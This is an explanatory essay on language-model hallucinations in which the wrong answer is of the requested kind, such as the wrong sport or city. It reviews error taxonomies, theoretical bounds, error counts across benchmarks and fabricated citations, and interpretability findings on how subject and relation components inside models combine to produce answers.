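# Right Schema, Wrong Specifics: When Language Models Name the Right Kind of Thing but the Wrong One

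## What the error is and what would make it distinct

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and then explained what pickleball is. The researchers ran Haiku as a base model, without the chat formatting that puts it in the role of an assistant. In that role, it declined to say what Batkin plays. Pickleball is the right kind of answer because it is a sport, but nothing in the prompt, and apparently nothing in the model's training, links the name to any sport.

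A right-category error is a wrong answer of the kind the question asked for, such as the wrong city for a birthplace. Such errors are a form of hallucination, the field's word for false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. They are easy to miss, because a reader who expects a country will notice at once if the answer is a month but may not notice if it is the wrong country. Researchers have not settled whether these errors are a distinct kind of failure, with its own mechanism and detectors, or whether any competent predictor's mistakes would look this way.

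### Facts and the ways to get them wrong

Most of the research uses facts with three parts: a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport) and an object (basketball). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) turned such facts into fill-in-the-blank statements and checked how highly a model ranked the true word among all the words it could have chosen. Factual recall means producing the object from the subject and the relation using only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt also contains text that points to a different object from the one in the weights.

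In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) define two sets that make the error types precise. For the prompt "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", S contains whatever is true of Bryant under some relation, such as basketball, NBA, Lakers and USA. R contains whatever correctly completes "plays the sport of" for some subject, such as basketball, tennis, golf and football. The right answer is in both sets. A wrong answer may be only in R, like tennis, only in S, like Lakers, or in neither.

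| Error | Example completion | Place in the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Right-category error | tennis | in R |
| Wrong-category error | March | outside R |
| True attribute that the question did not ask for | Lakers | in S, and only sometimes in R |
| Invented name of the right kind | "frostball" | in neither, though it sounds like a member of R |

True but unrequested attributes can overlap with the other rows, because some are the wrong kind of thing and others are the right kind. "Lakers" is the wrong kind. But one of the common errors in *FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual collection of facts, is giving a person's death date instead of their birth date, which is true of the person and is still a date. Any count based only on kind would include this as a right-category error, yet the cause is probably different, since the model seems to have found the right person but retrieved the wrong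 fact. Chughtai and colleagues saw something similar inside Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of its components still pushed the output towards "basketball".

There is more disagreement about whether an invented name counts as the right kind of thing. A fabricated father has a name that looks like a person's, but no such person exists. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, measured how often wrong answers were plausible fillers of the requested role. They accepted "France" when the correct answer was another country, but rejected "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin because they knew of no real person by that name. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, put fabricated entities in a separate class from errors of factual recall. The annotation guide in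 *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) similarly separates "invented" content from "entity" errors, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, where swapping one name makes the sentence true. These conventions are all defensible, but a study that accepted invented names as the right kind would report a higher share of right-category errors from the same answers.

Whether an answer is the right kind of thing also depends on how broad the category is. In an example that Xu and colleagues label a recall error, a model lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as three pre-trained language-processing models. TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words and is not pre-trained, so it is the right kind of thing if the category is "language-processing technique" but not if the category is "pre-trained model".

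An answer can be unsupported without being wrong. A model may have no basis for saying that Michael Batkin plays pickleball, but someone with that name may play it. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by making up subjects that their models should not know and counting any definite answer as a hallucination.

### Splitting the probability of an answer

A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the probability of any one answer splits into two factors:

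P(answer) = P(category) × P(answer given category)

P(category) is the total probability of all answers of the requested kind, here all sports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of 0.97 that the answer is a sport and, if it is a sport, a probability of 0.10 that it is pickleball. The probability of "pickleball" is then 0.97 × 0.10, or 0.097. In information theory, the surprise of an outcome, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Learning that the answer is a sport carries about 0.04 bits of surprise, and learning that the sport is pickleball adds about 3.3 more, so nearly all of the model's uncertainty is about the entity, here the particular sport.

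Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, built a similar split into a measuring instrument, for values that the prompt itself supplies. Their prompts assign a word to a key (KEY1 is "apple"), add hundreds of filler tokens and a competing assignment (KEY2 is "banana"), and then ask for KEY1. They work with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to candidate next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

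- GateGap is the highest logit among the candidate values minus the highest logit among all other tokens. If it is negative, the model does not output a candidate at all.
- ValueGap is the logit of the right candidate minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. If it is negative while GateGap is positive, the model outputs a candidate, and the wrong one.

Karim and colleagues argue that the two failures need different remedies, since the first is a problem of format or instruction-following and the second is a problem of getting information to the output. Restating the assignment close to the question raised the number of right answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 0 to 399 out of 400. That remedy works only if someone has the right value to restate, so it does not apply to facts the model never learned.

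The product formula holds for every predictor, including one that picks its answer in a single step, so it cannot show that a model determines the category and the entity separately. Researchers have to examine the model's computation to find out whether it does.

### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

Current language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, so the final word of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" can receive information about Jordan. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) acts on one position at a time and holds much of the model's factual knowledge. The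 model computes its logits from the final layer's vector at the last position.

Because the layers add their outputs together, researchers can work out how much a single component contributes to the logit for "basketball". But an experiment that compares only answers of the right kind leaves out how the model chooses that kind. Chughtai and colleagues point to a well-known study of the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The study compared the logits for "Mary" and "John", which isolates how the model picks the right name but leaves out how it settles on a name in the first place.

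Two common tools read a model's internal states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those states, such as whether the coming answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong word, for example, a probe by Karim and colleagues recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. A sparse autoencoder breaks the state, a dense vector, into a much larger set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can interpret many of them ("Texas", say). In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the usual number of features at 16 to 128 times the length of the vector. They also warn that reconstructing the vector from its features is imperfect and that small errors can build up.

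Researchers can also change a model's internal states and measure the effect on its output. In activation patching, they replace an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Zhang and colleagues use the example that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers first add random noise to the words "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". They then restore the original internal states one at a time, and the states that raise the probability again are the ones that carry the fact. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. This works because models seem to represent features as directions in that space, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes a good deal of evidence that they do.

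### The sceptical view

We may well need none of this machinery to explain the pickleball answer. The kind of answer is easier to predict than its identity. Thousands of sentences in the training data contain "so-and-so plays the sport of", and nearly all of them continue with a sport, whoever the person is. Which sport follows depends on the person, and the data contain little or nothing about most people. A good predictor would therefore get the kind right and then fall back on its answer prior, the probabilities it gives to answers for a relation when it knows nothing about the subject. Lindsey and colleagues call the completion reasonable behaviour, given that the model "essentially has to guess a plausible sport at random".

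Suppose that, in the earlier example with invented numbers, the true sport has a probability of 0.10 among sports. Of 1,000 answers drawn from the model, on average 97 are right, 873 name a wrong sport and 30 are not sports at all. About 97% of the errors are therefore of the right kind. This assumes only that the model has learned what sort of word comes next, so a high share of right-category errors is not evidence of a special mechanism.

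In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) supply the theory behind this view. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates fit the requested format, but all are wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

Their argument compares generating text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge, by accepting the texts to which it gives more than a certain probability. If no judge could do well on some class of facts, then no generator can either. The bound they prove is

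err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the model's rate of errors, err_iiv is its error rate as a judge ("is it valid?") on an even mix of valid and erroneous texts, |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Spelling follows patterns, so judging it is easy and models rarely misspell. Birthdays follow none. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes |V|/|E| tiny, and the bound bites. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had already derived a limit of this sort for arbitrary facts, and it depends on neither the transformer design nor the quality of the data.

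The theory classifies texts only as valid or invalid, so it does not distinguish right-category errors from other kinds. It extends naturally to them, though, because the category of an answer is a regularity that a model learns, while the specific entity is often an arbitrary fact that it cannot learn. The theory does not explain how a network arrives at one particular wrong date. A model could satisfy the bound and still have separate mechanisms for the kind of answer and for the entity.

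### Three tests

The sceptical view is the natural default, and it would take fairly specific findings to move a reader off it. Three would count.

Right-category and wrong-category errors should vary independently. Replacing a famous subject with an obscure one should produce more right-category errors and leave the rate of wrong-category errors about the same, and garbling the relation should do the reverse. If both rates rose and fell only with a model's general ability, there would be little reason to treat the errors as distinct. *X-FACTR* (2020), an early multilingual study that listed wrong entities and wrong types separately, suggests that restricting the model's output to the right class of entity could separate them. This rules out a date where the answer should be a place, but doesn't help the model choose among places. Independent variation is the weakest of the three tests, however,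 because a plain predictor that learned relations well and subjects badly would show much of the same pattern.

If the two computations are distinct, intervening on one should leave the other intact. This test comes from experimental psychology, where Saul Sternberg counted two processes as distinct if an experimenter can modify each without affecting the other (Kersten, 2016, *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*). Lindsey and colleagues did almost exactly this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened, those for saying a capital barely changed, and the model made right-category errors, naming other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital produced wrong-category errors, with answers that were not capitals.

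This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes. Also, deliberately making a correct answer wrong does not show that natural errors start at the same point.

Clean separations are possible but hard to establish in general. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether interpretability methods can isolate the causal effect of one concept from that of its neighbours, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching results can change substantially with the choice of metric and method. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) does describe a separation between the part of a model's internal space that controls the value the model reports and the part that controls the value it reasons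 with, where moving one need not move the other. Kersten warns that Sternberg's modules are functions that unfold over time, so a model could pass this test without storing the category in any one place.

Finally, a detector should respond differently to right-category errors than to other wrong answers, and it must not flag correct answers, which also belong to the right category. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

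Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, show how a different division of errors might pass a test of distinctness. They separate confident errors that can be corrected by rewording the prompt, or otherwise changing it or the sampling settings, from those that no such change corrects. They reason that if the two kinds are truly distinct, existing methods should work better on one than on the other. They re-evaluated 14 methods and found that fixes worked far better on the correctable errors, while for the others a model's internal signals were more informative than its output. This division is different from the one between right and wrong category, because naming the wrong city could be either kind of error.

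*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) treats "factual error within frame" as its own type of error, such as giving Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. Marín predicts that detectors will fail on these errors if they turn the question and the answer into vectors and compare the angles between them. The programs that produce such vectors learn to place texts with similar wording and topic close together, whether or not the texts are true, so the vectors for "Sydney" and "Canberra" should be too close for the detector to tell apart. Marín calls this a working hypothesis, and it applies only to detectors that use the text alone. A probe on the model's internal states has more information available.

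## How often wrong answers are of the right kind

Few studies count wrong answers of the right kind separately from those of the wrong kind, which researchers must do to find out whether the two vary independently. The clearest count is from 2020 and covers a type of model that few people now use to answer questions. Recent studies suggest that most wrong answers from current models are of the right kind, but these studies sort errors for other purposes and rarely have a class for answers of the wrong kind.

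### Counts from older models

*X-FACTR* sorted by hand more than 400 cases from M-BERT, the multilingual version of Google's 2018 model BERT. BERT is a masked model, meaning it learned to fill in blanked-out words rather than continue a text. The percentages below are shares of all answers, including the correct ones.

| Answer | Example | English | Spanish | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Apple makes the Macintosh 128K | 19.9% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
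| Repeats the subject | Malin Reuterwall plays with "the Reuterwall team" | 22.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Wrong entity | another country, another instrument | 16.7% | 29.1% | 18.7% |
| Uninformative | Switzerland is named after "him" | 18.2% | 9.8% | 26.8% |
| Wrong type | a date instead of a language | 7.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Related concept | a country instead of a town | 7.1% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Not a word | "D.D" as an instrument | 5.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
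| Right, but unlisted or wrongly inflected | a longer name for Germany | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |

About 8% of the English answers, or roughly a tenth of the errors, were of the wrong semantic type. This undercounts wrong-category errors, because "him" and "D.D" are not the right kind of answer either. Wrong entities, the closest match to right-category errors, made up only about a fifth of the English errors. A language model's mistakes therefore don't necessarily resemble the pickleball answer. M-BERT often failed to give the right kind of answer, and the pickleball pattern presumably became common as models got better at doing so.

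The wrong entity was often a default for the language. M-BERT tended to answer Athens when a Greek prompt called for a location, and in Spanish it said most musicians played the flute. Some answers marked wrong may also have been correct. The study's example is that Austria has diplomatic relations with the United States, which is true. A correct answer missing from the list of accepted answers will usually look like a right-category error, so incomplete lists inflate the count of these errors in particular.

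*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) showed with BERT-large that a prompt can teach a masked model the kind of answer without teaching it the fact. The paper used the fill-in-the-blank facts from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* and put ten solved examples of the same relation before each question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before a question about where Steve Jobs was born. None of the examples had the same answer as the question. The share of correct answers rose from 30% to 36%. On questions about a person's employer, the share of answers that were businesses rose by 99 percentage points but the share that were correct rose by only 12, so most of the new answers named the wrong business.

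Cao and colleagues then ranked the right answer against only the candidates of the same type. With the examples, its rank improved on 33% of questions, stayed the same on 35% and got worse on 31%, so the examples barely helped the model choose among entities. This result meets half of the requirement for independent variation, since wrong-category errors became less frequent while knowledge of the entity stayed about the same. But a plain predictor would show the same pattern, because the examples carried information about the category and none about the subject.

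### Deciding what counts as the right kind

Cao and colleagues took their categories from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each relation, they collected all the correct answers and followed the database's links upward from each one (for example, from "Chicago" to "big city" to "city"). They chose the narrowest class that covered more than 80% of the answers. This method is consistent and takes little work, but the categories depend on the dataset. For the relation "position held", it produced "religious servant", presumably because many people in the data were clergy. A wrong answer of "senator" would therefore count as the wrong type. The chosen class can also exclude up to a fifth of the correct answers.

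Human coders can avoid such oddities, but they still have to decide how broad a category is. The coders for *X-FACTR* put "Germany" under related concepts when the right answer was Melsungen, a German town. If the category is "place" rather than "town", Germany is a right-category error. If every related concept were counted this way, right-category errors would rise from 17% to 24% of the English answers.

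The effect can be much larger. In an invented example, a model gives 100 wrong answers when asked who wrote various pieces by Finnish composers. Twelve of the answers are other Finnish composers, 68 are composers from elsewhere, 15 are people who never composed anything, and 5 are not people. The share of errors in the right category is 95% if the category is "a person", 80% if it is "a composer" and 12% if it is "a Finnish composer". The wording of the question should determine which category applies, but it is often consistent with more than one.

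Many recent studies use a language model as the judge. Judges do well at comparing an answer with a reference, but sorting wrong answers by type is harder. Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to recognise 11 types of hallucination. On errors of factual recall, its F1 score was only 36 (F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, and 100 is perfect), largely because it classified these errors as correct statements. In an example from *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), GPT-4o sorted a system's failures into classes it had created itself. It put 5 answers under "incorrect entity substitution". The largest class contained 13 answers that differed from the reference only in wording or formatting, so they were not really errors.

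Labelling rules also affect the counts. For *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), annotators gave each wrong answer a single label. When several fitted, they chose the first in a fixed order: gaps in knowledge of the discipline, misunderstandings, faulty reasoning, factual inaccuracies, and problems of format. A wrong name that also revealed a gap in knowledge of the discipline would therefore not be counted as a factual inaccuracy.

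Test sets with artificial errors don't show how often models' wrong answers are naturally of the right kind, because the designers choose the mix of errors. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct text and trained on about 9,000 examples of each factual type. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, made 2,500 fake citations by editing titles, authors and other details.

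### Counts for current models

The largest recent count is from *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages. Each model answered every question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 98% of a sample of 600. The wrong answers fell into six types. The last column below follows from the study's definitions but is not part of the study.

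| Type of wrong answer | Share | Right kind of thing? |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring custom, belief, symbol or dish | 47.3% | Yes |
| A confusion of historical events, people or periods | 21.1% | Probably |
| Failure to give the exact local term or idiom | 19.0% | Unclear |
| A wrong date, number or statistic | 6.6% | Yes |
| A fixed expression taken too literally | 3.3% | Unclear |
| A wrong law or institution | 2.6% | Yes |

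On this reading, about 78% of the errors are of the right kind. The true share could be higher, but it could also be lower because the scheme has no type for wrong-category errors. If a model named a festival when the question asked for a dish, the answer would still have to go into one of the six types. The six types also add up to only 43,536 answers, while the accuracy figures for the 21 models imply about 57,000 wrong ones, so roughly a quarter of the errors are missing from the breakdown.

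In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave 20 models the names of 500 subjects from Wikipedia and, instead of asking fixed questions, had them list every fact they could as subject, relation and object. Another model then compared a sample of the statements with Wikipedia and other web pages. These sources contradicted 7.0% of the sampled statements, from 2.0% for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The paper's examples are typical right-category errors. A model gave Marie-Françoise Plissart's nationality as French instead of Belgian, and GPT-5.4 credited a house to the wrong architect. The most common relations among the contradicted statements included location, birth date, nationality and film director.

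The 7.0% is a minimum error rate, because the judge could neither confirm nor refute another 44% of the statements. Giordano and Razniewski do not say how many of the false objects were of the right kind. They also tested three models on 100 invented subjects, about which any statement is unsupported. GPT-5.4 produced 213 statements about 22 of these subjects, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91.

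Experts describe a similar pattern in longer answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten NASA scientists and engineers to write questions about their own papers. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, was given passages from the papers in its prompt and answered the questions. Without help, eight of the ten experts pointed out answers that got the high-level concepts right but the details wrong. Only one noticed invented citation details without help, but eight did with a checklist. These are counts of experts, not answers, so they don't give an error rate. They do suggest that unaided readers will undercount errors, even in answers about papers they wrote.

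"Details" is also a broader class than entities because it includes values, terminology and notation. In one answer to an earlier question, the model expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem", when BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction. That is the right kind of thing if the category is "technical term", but a boundary value problem is a type of mathematical problem, not a source of noise.

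No one seems to have asked current models ordinary factual questions and sorted every wrong answer by whether it was the right kind of thing. Lu and colleagues come closest with their measure of plausible fillers, but they aimed to link hallucination to linear relations. There also seems to be no recent breakdown by kind of answer, which would show whether wrong-category errors are more common for, say, people than for dates.

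### Fabricated references

References are a good test case because each field has an obvious category (a title, author names, a year) and public databases usually hold the right value. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write roughly 108,000 references on computer-science topics from memory. They checked each field against a database of publications and had a model with web search re-examine the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample of 200.

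Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the strongest of the nine models. When the prompt asked for 15 references at once, it got the authors right in 13% of them, the venue in 39%, the title in 40%, the year in 41% and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) in 54%. All five were right in only 8% of references. The authors were the least accurate field for every model, perhaps because a list of several names offers more chances to go wrong. But the models had to fill in a form with a labelled slot for each field, which nearly fixed the category of each answer. A form like this will produce a high share of right-category errors whatever goes on inside the model.

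Web search reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search turned on. Given the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for full reference entries, the models got 83.6% of the fields right but only 50.9% of the entries entirely right. Accuracy per field was 27.7 percentage points lower for very recent papers than for widely cited ones. Some errors affected a single field, while in other cases the author, title and venue were wrong together, as though the entry belonged to a different paper. Such an entry would count as three right-category errors in a study that counts by field, but only one in a study that counts by reference.

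Fabricated references also turn up in published work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 of them in 14 papers on computing education. One had a real title and venue, but every author was wrong. The number of fabricated references at the field's SIGCSE symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. According to *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), such references look plausible because they pair a real venue with an unknown title, recombine surnames from the right research area, or slightly reword the title of a real paper. Each part of the reference looks fine by itself, but the combination matches no publication.

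How many fabricated citations count as right-category errors depends almost entirely on how the category is defined. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which Ansari hand-sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. Of these, 66 were fabricated outright and 27 were partly corrupted. Nearly all 100 are in the right category if it is "something that looks like a reference", but at most 34 are if it is "a published paper", because that excludes the 66 outright fabrications. These citations had also got past the papers' authors and reviewers, who would probably have caught a month in place of an author's name, so published references are a sample biased towards errors of the right kind.

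### What a high share can show

A high share of right-category errors is not evidence of a special mechanism, since a plain predictor would produce one too. The share also doesn't show how much a model knows. Suppose a model knows the names of 200 sports but nothing about athletes, and picks a sport at random whenever a question asks for one. It is right 0.5% of the time, and all of its errors are of the right kind. But all of the errors are also of the right kind for a model that knows the sport of 99 athletes in every 100 and names a wrong sport for the last one.

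The share can also change for reasons unrelated to how a model handles categories. A model that gives 450 right-category and 50 wrong-category errors in 1,000 answers has a share of 90%. If its successor gets more facts right and gives 50 of each error, the share falls to 50%, although the successor is no worse at giving the right kind of answer. To test whether the two error rates vary independently, researchers need both as fractions of all answers. The *X-FACTR* figures are given this way, but most of the recent ones are not.

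A more informative test is whether the wrong answers fall in a narrower category than the one the question asked for. In the example of the Finnish pieces, 12% of the wrong answers were Finnish composers. If the questions did not mention Finland, and only 2% of the composers that the model names for pieces in general are Finnish, then the model must have used some information about the Finnish pieces.

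Cao and colleagues measured a baseline for this by hiding the subject, so that BERT had to complete "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers with the subject hidden correlated above 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was included. They also built a set of questions in which every correct answer to a relation was equally common. The five most common correct answers covered about 8% of these questions, but BERT's five most common answers covered 52%. Much of BERT's output about a person therefore did not depend on who the person was.

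The errors on the *MSQA* questions might be different. Chen and colleagues observe that models often seem to know the broad region or topic and then choose something better known worldwide, which would mean that the models use some of the information in the question. But without a baseline like the one for BERT, it is hard to say how much these answers differ from guesses.

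## How a model works out what kind of answer is wanted

When Cao and colleagues hid the subject of a question, BERT often gave much the same answers, so those answers must have depended largely on the wording of the relation. Chughtai and colleagues describe how this can happen inside Pythia-2.8b. The model scores each possible answer by adding up contributions from many components. Some components respond to the subject, while others respond to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind at once.

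They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of", and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. The right answer usually ranked first, so their evidence comes mostly from correct answers. In every prompt the subject precedes the relation, as in "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Early layers add stored facts about Jordan to the vector at the last token of his name, before the model has processed the relation. Later attention heads copy information to the final "of", where the model produces its answer.

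### Splitting a score by where it came from

Researchers call the measurement of a single component's contribution to a logit direct logit attribution. It relies on the step from the final vector to the logits being close to linear. Chughtai and colleagues extended the method to show which earlier token a head's contribution came from. For a head h, a source position k and a candidate answer w, the contribution is

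c(h, k, w) = [LN(a_k × LN(x_k) × W_V × W_O) × W_U]_w

where

- x_k is the residual stream at position k when it enters the head's layer;
- a_k is the share of its attention that the head, working at the final position, gives to position k;
- W_V and W_O are the head's own weights, which determine what it copies;
- W_U is the matrix that turns a vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary;
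- LN is a normalisation step that rescales a vector.

If the outer LN uses one fixed scale for the whole prompt, summing c over all positions gives the head's total contribution to w. The method captures only direct effects, so a head's score leaves out any influence it has by changing what a later layer does.

For each relation, they averaged the contributions to the correct answer over all the prompts and took a ratio:

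ratio(h) = (average contribution from the subject's tokens) / (average contribution from the relation's tokens)

Heads with a ratio above 10 are subject heads, those with a ratio below 1/10 are relation heads, and the rest are mixed. The paper acknowledges that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

### The four kinds of contribution

| Component | What it raises on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | Share of the correct answer's score, all prompts |
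|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about Jordan, such as basketball and NBA | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many sports, whoever the subject is | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Many sports, with something extra for basketball | 27% |
| MLP layers at the final position | Many sports, whoever the subject is | 30% |

The shares exclude several components that lowered the correct answer's score. Relation heads and MLP layers together contribute more than half of the total, but they do little to separate basketball from tennis because they raise the scores of both. The subject heads and mixed heads have to separate the two.

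Subject heads are specialised. One raised basketball for basketball players and no other sport for anyone, while another raised Italy, Rome and Roman for the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads that paid more attention to the name when the question asked for a country or city, and all of them concerned countries. Such heads would let the relation influence what the model reads from the subject.

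Relation heads promote tokens from categories that don't quite match the one the question asks for. On the Jordan prompt, the most important head promoted soccer, tennis and cricket, but also ballet and violin. The second most important promoted football and chess along with opera, guitar and JavaScript. The category seems closer to "things a person can play or do" than to "sports". The MLP layers matched the requested category more closely in some cases. When the prompt asked for the country of the Eiffel Tower, their highest-scoring tokens included Niger, Georgia and the beginning of Burkina Faso, but they did not favor France.

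A mixed head draws on both the name and the relation. On the Jordan prompt, head 15 of layer 22 added 0.40 to "basketball" from the name's tokens and 1.03 from the relation's tokens. "Basketball" was the head's top token from the name, but from the relation it came second to "games", which got 1.08. In total, "basketball" led "games" by 1.43 to 1.35.

The other sports often rank just below the right one. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", football ranked first in the whole vocabulary, golf third, baseball fourth and hockey sixth. "Quarterback", which describes Brady but isn't a sport, ranked fifth. Wrong answers of the right kind don't always rank this high. For the capital of England, London ranked first, but the next-highest capital on the researchers' list was Kuala Lumpur, in 36th place.

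### An example with invented scores

Suppose the contributions for the Jordan prompt are as follows, in a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and only two sports.

| Source of the score | basketball | tennis | NBA | any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed heads, from the subject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed heads, from the relation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
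| MLP layers | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these values over all tokens. Basketball gets 99.3% and tennis 0.7%. NBA gets almost nothing, although the subject heads raised its logit as much as basketball's.

Without the subject's contribution, basketball and tennis tie at 15, and NBA falls to 0 with the rest of the vocabulary. Each sport then has a probability of 49.6%, and all the other tokens share the remaining 0.8%. The model is still almost certain to name a sport, but it has no information that favors either one. With twenty sports in the vocabulary instead of two, each would get about 5%.

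Removing the relation's contributions instead leaves basketball and NBA tied at 5, but each has a probability of only 0.3%, and the other tokens share the rest. The model would probably produce something unrelated to sport. On this account, the two kinds of error can vary independently, since losing the subject causes right-category errors and losing the relation causes wrong-category errors.

The sports tie exactly only because the numbers are invented. Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads and MLP layers favour some answers over others, and largely the same ones from one subject to the next. A real model with no information about the subject would therefore tend towards a default answer.

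A simple statistical predictor that combined evidence from the relation with evidence from the subject would do the same arithmetic, because adding logits is equivalent to multiplying odds. The model can also score individual sports without first choosing a category, because all the contributions go into a single total. The finding is more specific than the sceptical view only in that the two kinds of evidence come largely from different components, which researchers can alter separately.

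### How far the relation's contribution ignores the subject

To test this separation, Chughtai and colleagues used activation patching. They took the outputs of the five most important relation heads from a prompt about one subject and put them into the same prompt about another. On the sports prompts, the right sport should have become less likely if those heads carried information about the athlete, but on average it did not. For "is in the country of", the probability of the right country did not fall either, though its lead over the other subject's country shrank slightly. Swapping the MLP outputs at the final position also did not hurt performance on the sports prompts. For some other relations the MLP outputs did depend on the subject, and the paper does not explain those cases.

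They also cut each component's direct route to the logits and measured the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability. For "is in the country of", the loss before any cuts was 0.51, a probability of about 60%. Cutting off the subject heads lowered the probability to about 17%, and cutting off the relation heads lowered it to under 2%. On the sports prompts, cutting off the subject heads lowered it only from about 51% to 45%, presumably because the mixed heads also carry information about the athlete. These figures confirm that the components matter, but they do not show which kind of error replaced the right answer, because the loss is the same whether the lost probability goes to tennis or to March.

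The separation looks weaker in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model but still small by current standards. One head attended only to the relation's tokens, yet it raised basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. The researchers suspected that an earlier head had already copied facts about the athlete onto the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the name, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. They warn that the mechanisms they found may not be universal and that larger models probably use more sophisticated ones.

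The blocking experiment suggests that when the subject is unknown, its name carries no facts about a sport to copy onto the word "sport", so the head should again raise sports in general. A larger model could then mix subject and relation thoroughly when it knows the answer and still fall back on the category when it doesn't. This is an inference, because the experiment used famous athletes.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of a similar arrangement in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built attribution graphs, which map how the features active on a prompt raise or lower one another and the final output. When they asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, the graph showed two routes to "basketball". One ran from features for Jordan through features for basketball, and the other was a general "say a sport" pathway that the word "sport" triggered. They found such parallel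 routes on almost every prompt they studied.

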